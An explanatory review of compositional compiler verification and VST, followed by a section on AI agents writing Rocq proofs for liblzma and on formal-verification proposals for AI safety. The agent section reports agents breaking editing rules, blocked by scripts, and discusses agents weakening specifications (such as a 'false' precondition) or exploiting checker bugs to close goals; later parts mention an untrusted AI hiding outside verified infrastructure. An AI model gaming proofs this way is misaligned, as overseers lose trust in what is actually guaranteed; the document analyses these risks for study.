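In *CompCertM*, Song, Cho and colleagues (2020) restored support for assembly modules and found a flaw in how Compositional CompCert had modelled them. That model gives each call into an assembly module its own copy of the registers. Suppose g is written in assembly and overwrites the register holding k without restoring it. In the model, the register still holds 7 when f resumes, so f returns 10. On a real processor, f adds whatever value g left there. The theorem was therefore about an idealized linked program that could behave correctly when the real one didn't, a problem Stewart had also discussed in his 2015 thesis. Song and colleagues classify such behaviour as undefined, and they proved that their repaired model allows every behaviour of ordinary linked assembly. They also let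 each compiler phase keep the memory relation from its original proof, whereas Compositional CompCert had required all phases to use the same one.

In *CompCertO*, Koenig and Shao (2021) define how a call in one language corresponds to a call in another. In their simplified example, the C call sqr(3) corresponds to an assembly state in which the program counter points to sqr, the register ebx holds 3, and the return address is on the stack. Each compiler phase has its own correspondence, and Koenig and Shao use algebraic rules to derive the whole compiler's correspondence from these.

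| Compiler | What it can link | Growth in the proofs of phases |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional CompCert | C and assembly | 146% |
| SepCompCert | C compiled by CompCert | under 4% |
| CompCertM | C and assembly | 19% |
| CompCertO | C and assembly | 3% |

These figures are only a rough guide because they start from different versions of CompCert, the theorems differ, and they leave out supporting theory, which is about 11,000 lines for CompCertO. Still, the gap between the first row and the rest is too large to be explained by how the figures were counted. Two later papers build on CompCertO. *Fully Composable and Adequate Verified Compilation with Direct Refinements between Open Modules* (2023) reduces CompCertO's chain of correspondences to a single direct one between C and assembly, and *End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation*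 (2025) uses CompCertO's style of simulation to prove safety.

Beringer and Appel (2019) write in *Abstraction and Subsumption in Modular Verification of C Programs* that VST relies on Leroy's proof of the standard compiler. So Compositional CompCert did not become part of the toolchain, although some changes to the memory model from the 2014 work did reach CompCert. VST's users have probably lost little, since Song and colleagues describe the standard CompCert of 2020 as already supporting separate compilation of C and lacking only links to handwritten assembly.

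### When two specifications of one function differ

Proofs about source code have a boundary problem of their own. In VST, f's proof can give g the cell x and keep everything else in a frame, so the star does for named memory roughly what the ownership labels do in the compiler proof. (The saved register never appears in f's proof, because it does not exist in C.) But the person verifying f and the person verifying g may write down different specifications of g:

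```
φ, proved for g:     before:  p ↦ any value
                     after:   p ↦ 3

ψ, assumed for f:    before:  p ↦ any value * q ↦ 8
                     after:   p ↦ some n from 1 to 9 * q ↦ 8
```

Beringer and Appel deal with this through specification subsumption. They write φ <: ψ when any function that satisfies φ can stand in wherever the program needs one that satisfies ψ. Leaving out technicalities, the condition is:

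```
φ <: ψ   if, whenever ψ's precondition holds, there is an assertion F such that
    ψ's precondition         implies   F * φ's precondition
    F * φ's postcondition    implies   ψ's postcondition
```

In the example, F is q ↦ 8, and the rest follows because 3 lies between 1 and 9. Logicians had studied similar rules for small languages before separation logic existed. Beringer and Appel added the frame F and made the rule work for function pointers.

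Their example is a "pile", a collection of integers. A program can add numbers to it and get their total. One implementation keeps a linked list. A faster one keeps only the running total, and in its natural specification, adding n changes the total from s to s + n. Clients, however, should use a specification that works for both versions, in which adding n puts n at the front of a mathematical list. This list specification can be derived from the running-total one by taking s to be the sum of the list, without looking at the C code again. For example, the list [2, 5] is stored as 7, and adding 4 gives [4, 2, 5], stored as 11.

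Subsumption also saved work on real code. The proofs about mbedTLS's random bit generator had verified the seeding function twice, once against a concrete specification and once against an abstract one. A 60-line subsumption proof replaced the second proof, which had taken 202 lines.

### Verified Software Units

Subsumption concerns one function at a time. Beringer (2021), in *Verified Software Units*, extended the approach to whole modules, and Software Foundations' *Introduction to Verified Software Units*, a textbook chapter, credits him with both the design and the implementation. C programmers already hide data by declaring `struct stack;` in a header file and defining its fields only in the .c file. A Verified Software Unit does the same for proofs. Beringer (2021), in *Compositional verification of modular C programs using VST and VSU*, uses a stack to explain its three parts:

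- a declaration of abstract predicates, such as "p points to a stack holding the list σ", with the properties that clients may use but without the definition;
- specifications of the exported functions in terms of those predicates, so that `push` turns a stack holding σ into one holding i followed by σ;
- the unit itself, which defines the predicate, here by means of a linked list, and contains the proofs about all its functions, including private ones.

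Someone could later replace the linked list with an array. They would have to redo the stack's proofs, but not those of any client.

To link two units, Rocq has to check that what one module proves is good enough for what the other assumes. For a.c and b.c this comes to:

```
unit A:   needs g : ψ       provides f : "returns a number from 8 to 16"
unit B:   needs nothing     provides g : φ
check:    φ <: ψ
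A + B:    needs nothing     provides f and g
```

The proof of f relies only on ψ, so it establishes a range for the result rather than the exact value 10, but g could store 5 instead of 3 without any change to f's proof. Beringer describes the linking as mostly automated. Linking also merges the two modules' Clight syntax trees. Once every unit has been linked, including the one with `main`, the result is an ordinary whole program to which VST's soundness theorem applies. People can therefore write proofs in separate parts without a special theorem about separate compilation.

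The case studies are small programs that use common C programming techniques. The most interesting one imitates objects. Each "point" begins with a pointer to a table of two functions, `get` and `set`, which clients call through the table. One implementation stores the number directly, while the other stores its negative, plus a flag for the smallest integer, whose negative would not fit. Both satisfy the same interface, and a program can use them side by side. Beringer also verified features familiar from object-oriented languages, such as inheritance. A follow-up paper, *Verified Software Units for Simple DFA Modules and Objects in C* (Beringer 2022), verifies finite state machines both as linked modules and as objects. Programmers often generate such machines automatically from higher-level descriptions. These examples are good evidence that the method can express common C designs, but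 much weaker evidence of how well it would work on a large code base, where the main difficulty may be finding interfaces that stay fixed.

### Specifications for compiled modules

Even with all of this, a compiled module has no specification of its own, so someone who wants to verify an assembly program that calls the compiled g has no triple for g to work with. Abate, Liotati and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Separation Logic Specifications through Compilation*, show how to obtain one from the source proof. Their running example is the command x := x + 1, which satisfies {x ↦ n} x := x + 1 {x ↦ n + 1}. The compiled code loads x from its memory cell a into register r0, puts 1 in r1, adds, and stores the result. Its specification is:

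```
before:   r0 ↦ any value * r1 ↦ any value * a ↦ n
after:    r0 ↦ n + 1 * r1 ↦ 1 * a ↦ n + 1
```

The registers do not appear in the source proof, but a usable target specification has to list them, because an assembly program would lose anything important it kept in r0. Abate and colleagues prove a simulation that matches each read or write of x with a read or write of the cell a, and tracks the registers in between. From this and the source proof, they derive the target specification without verifying the compiled code again.

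The result extends to modules that are verified and compiled separately and then linked. In one example, two functions in different modules call each other, alternately decrementing a shared counter and passing ownership of it with each call. Rocq has checked all the proofs.

This compiler is much simpler than CompCert. It translates a small language, whose variables hold natural numbers, into an idealized assembly language, and it does not have to handle the stack frames and escaping addresses that made f and g difficult. Abate and colleagues also note that some source assertions may have no counterpart in the target. A version for VST would have to carry Verifiable C's much richer assertions through all of CompCert's phases, and nobody has done that yet.

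## AI agents as proof writers, and what AI safety writers want from verification

Most of the work in a VST proof goes into steps that Rocq can check but cannot find. In August 2026, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues reported in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* that they had given these steps to Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, which wrote proofs about existing C code in liblzma, a widely used compression library.

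In 2024 an attacker hid a backdoor in liblzma's releases, which showed how many systems rely on the library. The attack went through the release and build process, so a proof about the decoder's source code would not have stopped it. The team was targeting memory errors, the largest class of exploited vulnerabilities in C code. It had also considered SQLite, Lua and Brotli, but these were too large or used C features that VST does not support.

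### What the agents could change

Each C function has a functional specification, which the team calls a model, and an API specification. People review and approve both, and the agents write the proofs. Each proving agent may edit only one file. It may add helper lemmas if it proves them, but it may not change definitions or theorem statements. Scripts block some forbidden actions because agents occasionally broke the rules out of confusion.

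As with VST's tactics, nobody has to trust the agents, because the kernel rejects a wrong proof. The length of a proof doesn't matter much either. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) quotes a 2005 message in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, argued that if the logic is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten. His argument assumes that the checker is sound. As noted earlier, people are unlikely to exploit a bug in Rocq by accident, but that is less reassuring if an agent looks for one to exploit. No agent seems to have done so in the liblzma work, where the team also had Rocq list every assumption behind each theorem.

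The kernel offers no such protection against a bad specification. Suppose an agent could rewrite specifications and produced this one:

```
before:  false
after:   the output buffer holds the decompressed data
```

Every program satisfies a specification whose precondition no call ever meets. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, since the theorem is true, but the theorem doesn't apply to any real call.

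### An invariant that was too weak

One incident shows how the rule worked in practice. LZMA2 data comes in chunks, some compressed and some uncompressed. An outer decoder reads each chunk's header, then either passes the contents to an inner decoder or copies them. It may run out of input partway through a header and resume on a later call, so it records what to do after the header in a variable, `next_sequence`. The inner decoder goes through several stages of preparation. In the "Sized" stage, the amount of output to produce is set, but the outer decoder has not yet reset the inner one for use.

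A proving agent reached a goal that required `next_sequence` not to be "Copy" while the inner decoder was Sized. The goal was unprovable because the invariant allowed that combination. The agent stopped and filed a report explaining this and why the combination never arises in the C code: only the path for uncompressed chunks selects Copy, and that path does not change the inner decoder, while a decoder becomes Sized only on the path for compressed chunks. The agent also wrote a stronger clause, marked as not to be applied without the owner's approval.

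The specification's owner checked the argument and accepted the clause. Agents then had to prove the clause at nine places in the code that produce the condition, and at every place that uses it. The same gap later turned up on another path, and the team closed it the same way.

An invariant used only inside a proof needs no such review, because a wrong one just makes the proof fail. This clause was part of the frozen specification, so changing it changed what the theorem guarantees. The agent's diagnosis was good, and letting it apply its own fix would have done no harm here. But an agent tasked with closing goals can also do so by weakening the specification, and the kernel would accept the proof either way.

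### What the proofs establish

The team completed proofs for 22 functions in the decoder and five supporting functions. Each theorem covers one function and establishes memory safety and partial correctness, but not termination.

The largest proof covers the 338 lines of C in `lzma_decode` and has 183,268 lines, or 542 per line of C. Appel's handwritten SHA-256 proof has about 27 lines per line of C, and the agents' proof for `lzma2_decode`, the outer decoder, has 58. Much of the difference comes from a macro that saves the decoder's state and returns. It expands 32 times inside `lzma_decode`, and the proof has to establish the whole postcondition at each exit. The agents also repeated themselves. In the 28 files that hold most of the proof, about 42% of the lines belong to blocks that recur word for word, and one 18-part argument appears 63 times.

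Nobody needs to read all this, but Rocq has to check it, and checking a single file could take hours and up to 20 gigabytes of memory. The work on `lzma_decode` took 1,595 agent sessions over 70 days on a machine with 128 processor cores. To divide the work, the team built a tool that takes one goal from a proof in progress and turns it into a separate lemma for another agent.

People made mistakes in the models too. Before attempting the demanding proofs, the team ran the C decoder under a debugger, recorded its state at the start and end of each call, and compared the results with the model's. This led to six corrections. Some were to values that affect only later calls, and a check of the final output might have missed those errors.

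The work also exposed undefined behaviour in liblzma, which lets a caller pass a null pointer when there is no input left. The raw LZMA1 decoder then adds zero to the null pointer and later subtracts one null pointer from another. The C standard that the team used defines neither operation. Most compilers probably produce harmless code for both, so the defect is minor, but the proof does not cover it. The precondition of `lzma_decode` excludes that call, so a caller can still trigger the undefined behaviour through liblzma's public interface even though the function's proof is complete and correct. Shlyakhtun and colleagues state the exclusion openly, but someone who heard only that the function was "proved memory-safe" would not know about it.

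Several other conditions limit the result:

- The team rewrote parts of the source. `lzma_decode` relies on Duff's device, a trick in which a `switch` jumps into the middle of a loop. Verifiable C does not support this, so the team substituted an explicit state machine, and it also replaced a `goto` and several structure assignments. No proof shows that the new code is equivalent to the released library.
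- The theorems assume that `malloc` and `free` behave as specified.
- Each theorem assumes specifications for the functions it calls, and the team has not shown that these always match the ones proved elsewhere. Beringer's linking of verified modules exists to make that check.
- The proofs leave out all the encoders and the code that parses the `.xz` file format.

The project also has no human baseline, and the team did not record how long people spent on reviews or what the agents cost. The project therefore shows that agents can write such proofs, but not how much labour they save.

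### Proofs with nobody reviewing the specification

AI agents have quickly become good at writing proofs. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (Bayazıt, Li and Si, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 failed on 520 of 579 theorems from a project on distributed systems. The newer models tested in the study did well mainly on small proofs, and the study deliberately left out projects that use separation logic. By October 2026, *RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) had reported an agent that proved 90% of the theorems sampled from one Rocq benchmark and 96% from another. General-purpose coding agents did about as well at a higher price. These benchmarks reuse theorems that people had already stated, so they do not test whether an agent can tell that a statement needs repair.

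Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, removed people from the process. Their agents received written requirements for a program that interprets the 47 basic instructions of RISC-V, a processor design. Within 30 minutes, the agents produced the specifications, code and proofs, 1,859 lines of Rocq in all. Rocq then translated the verified part into C++. The program passed all 265 tests and ran for 12 hours on random inputs without crashing.

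That is impressive engineering, and starting from new code avoids C's pointers. But the agents chose which properties to prove, and a language model also generated the tests. If the model misread an instruction in the requirements, the same mistake could enter the code, the specification and the test, leaving all three consistent with each other. This is fairly unlikely with a processor manual, which is precise, but it would be a much bigger worry for a program with vague requirements.

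### What safety writers have asked for

Three months after the interview with Beringer, MIRI (2014) listed expanding verified libraries and compilers, "such as the Verified Software Toolchain", among projects that could help make artificial general intelligence safe. It suggested focusing on toolchains newer than those for C. MIRI's own research instead tried to work out what one should want from an artificial general intelligence, reasoning that verification cannot establish safety if nobody knows what to specify.

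In a 2013 essay, MIRI gave two reasons not to expect certainty from proofs: the specification may fail to capture what people care about, and the proof may contain an error. Machine checking largely removes the second problem. As an example of the first, MIRI described Michael Rabin's 1979 encryption scheme, which he proved secure as long as factoring large numbers is hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker who could trick the user into decrypting a chosen message could break the scheme much more easily. The proof was sound, but its definition of an attack was too narrow. MIRI also suggested that people might verify only the top control layer of an early general AI.

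Ten years later, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, turned the hope into a research programme. They want AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee built from three components, which have rough counterparts in VST:

| Component | In a VST proof | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| World model | CompCert's definition of C | How the system's outputs affect the world |
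| Safety specification | A function's precondition and postcondition | Which effects are acceptable |
| Verifier | Rocq's kernel | A proof checker, or a method that bounds the probability of harm |

The main text of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper mentions neither VST nor CompCert, though one of its examples is having AI replace old software with verified versions. ARIA, a British government research agency, funds a programme on these ideas that Dalrymple started. Its first plan was to show that powerful AI could work behind a "gatekeeper" that checks proofs, and to build agreement that such AI should be deployed only this way. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann says timely international agreement has become less likely. The programme now builds tools that AI agents can use to produce formal proofs, and applies them first to cybersecurity. The thesis includes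 Leroy's CompCert paper in its reading list but does not name VST.

The shift brings the programme much closer to what VST already does. Ammann also expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to inspect carefully. The liblzma team ended up dividing the work the same way.

### The code around a model

Companies run AI models on ordinary software, and VST suits some of it: the cryptography that protects a model's weights, the parsers that read untrusted files, and the code that isolates one program from another. A VST proof covers every permitted input, however capable the attacker who devises it. Ammann cites seL4, a small operating-system kernel verified with other tools, which withstood sustained attack by professional testers in systems including a manned helicopter.

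In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro want designs that stay safe even against hostile AI. Omohundro later explained in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that his main aim was to protect infrastructure. He also described a pattern he considers hugely important, in which an untrusted AI supplies a design together with a proof, and a trusted system checks the proof before using the design. This is the same idea as proof-carrying code, which Beringer worked on early in his career, except that the supplier is an AI.

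Another commenter accepted that people could prove that a C program has no buffer overflows or never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. The commenter's harder example was a program that must also never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. The harmful sequence of requests might look innocent, and writing the specification would require knowing the bug. Advocates would answer that the database needs verifying too. Omohundro concedes that the transition could be very hard, with old systems still exposed, and that an AI might hide outside the verified infrastructure.

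In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, the speaker broadly favours using AI to build verified software but denies that it can replace work on AI safety, partly because building verified software instead of general AI would be uncompetitive. Dalrymple and colleagues respond to worries about cost by saying that much of it is one-off, and that checking each new system should be cheaper once people have good specifications and scalable tools. That seems plausible for libraries such as liblzma, whose specifications change slowly.

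### The network and the world

VST could also, in principle, verify the C code that runs a neural network. The specification would be that for weights w and input x, the program returns f(w, x), where f is the network's arithmetic. The theorem would hold for any weights, so it would apply equally to a helpful network and a dangerous one. Proving that a network is safe would require replacing f with a specification of safe behaviour, and chatbots have no equivalent of the federal standard that the SHA-256 specification followed.

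Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is hard to specify. People disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases, and a measurable substitute may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for the substitute. They suggest specifying the whole system instead of the network. Engineers can state that a car must not collide with anything without defining what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly. They also point out that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the AI should do. This is true, but those approaches do not usually promise a guarantee, so a vague statement is less of a problem for them.

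Tegmark proposes replacing the network with verified code. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool studied it and wrote a Python program that used the same algorithm, and his group then proved in the verification language Dafny that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly. He calls it a toy example. It shows that people can sometimes replace a learned algorithm with verifiable code, but the specification of addition was already known. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a good chess player's strategy is far more complex than the rules of chess, so they prefer to model the world and leave the network opaque.

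That makes the world model the hard part. VST barely needs one, because its specifications relate a function's inputs to its outputs and the state of memory, whereas safety specifications have to relate an AI's outputs to what happens afterwards. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that anyone will have adequate models soon. He doesn't mention VST or CompCert, but uses the software of the Perseverance Mars lander as a comparison. Engineers verified that bugs in the code would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. By his figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would have lowered the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

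Dickson's hardest case is a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless. In 2022 researchers could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has some 36 trillion cells. A critic of his post replied that Dickson was arguing against a stronger claim than the one being made, since Dalrymple and colleagues also propose DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make pathogens on a given list. This narrower goal is much more realistic, but it gives no protection against a pathogen missing from the list.

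Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general reply: a guarantee can include the model's own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

```
(1 − ε)^n
```

For a thousand steps and ε of one in a million, this is 99.9%. If ε is one in a thousand, it falls to 37%. The formula is correct, but ε has to come from observation, so the proof still depends on the kind of empirical evidence it was meant to improve on. They add that any safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. It would not show that people could read or check such a model. For human behaviour, they suggest the cautious alternative of proving safety for a whole range of possible actions. VST treats a function's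 callers in much the same way. However, the wider the range, the less an AI can do while remaining provably safe.

Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them rather than one with a different circuit board or a hidden backdoor. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that provably reveals tampering, from sensors up to processors. Ammann treats the question as open. The problem already arises for liblzma, whose verified source differs from the code people run, though comparing two versions of a C file is far easier than inspecting a chip.

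Finally, Dickson predicted that AI would not help much with serious threats until it was superintelligent, by which time it would be too late. He accepted that it would help with proving, but expected modelling and specification to remain the obstacles. Omohundro, replying in 2024, cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. The results from liblzma and the Rocq benchmarks support Omohundro on proof writing. Dickson's doubt about specifications has held up better, although the agent that found the weak invariant also worked out the correct repair, which is slight evidence against him.
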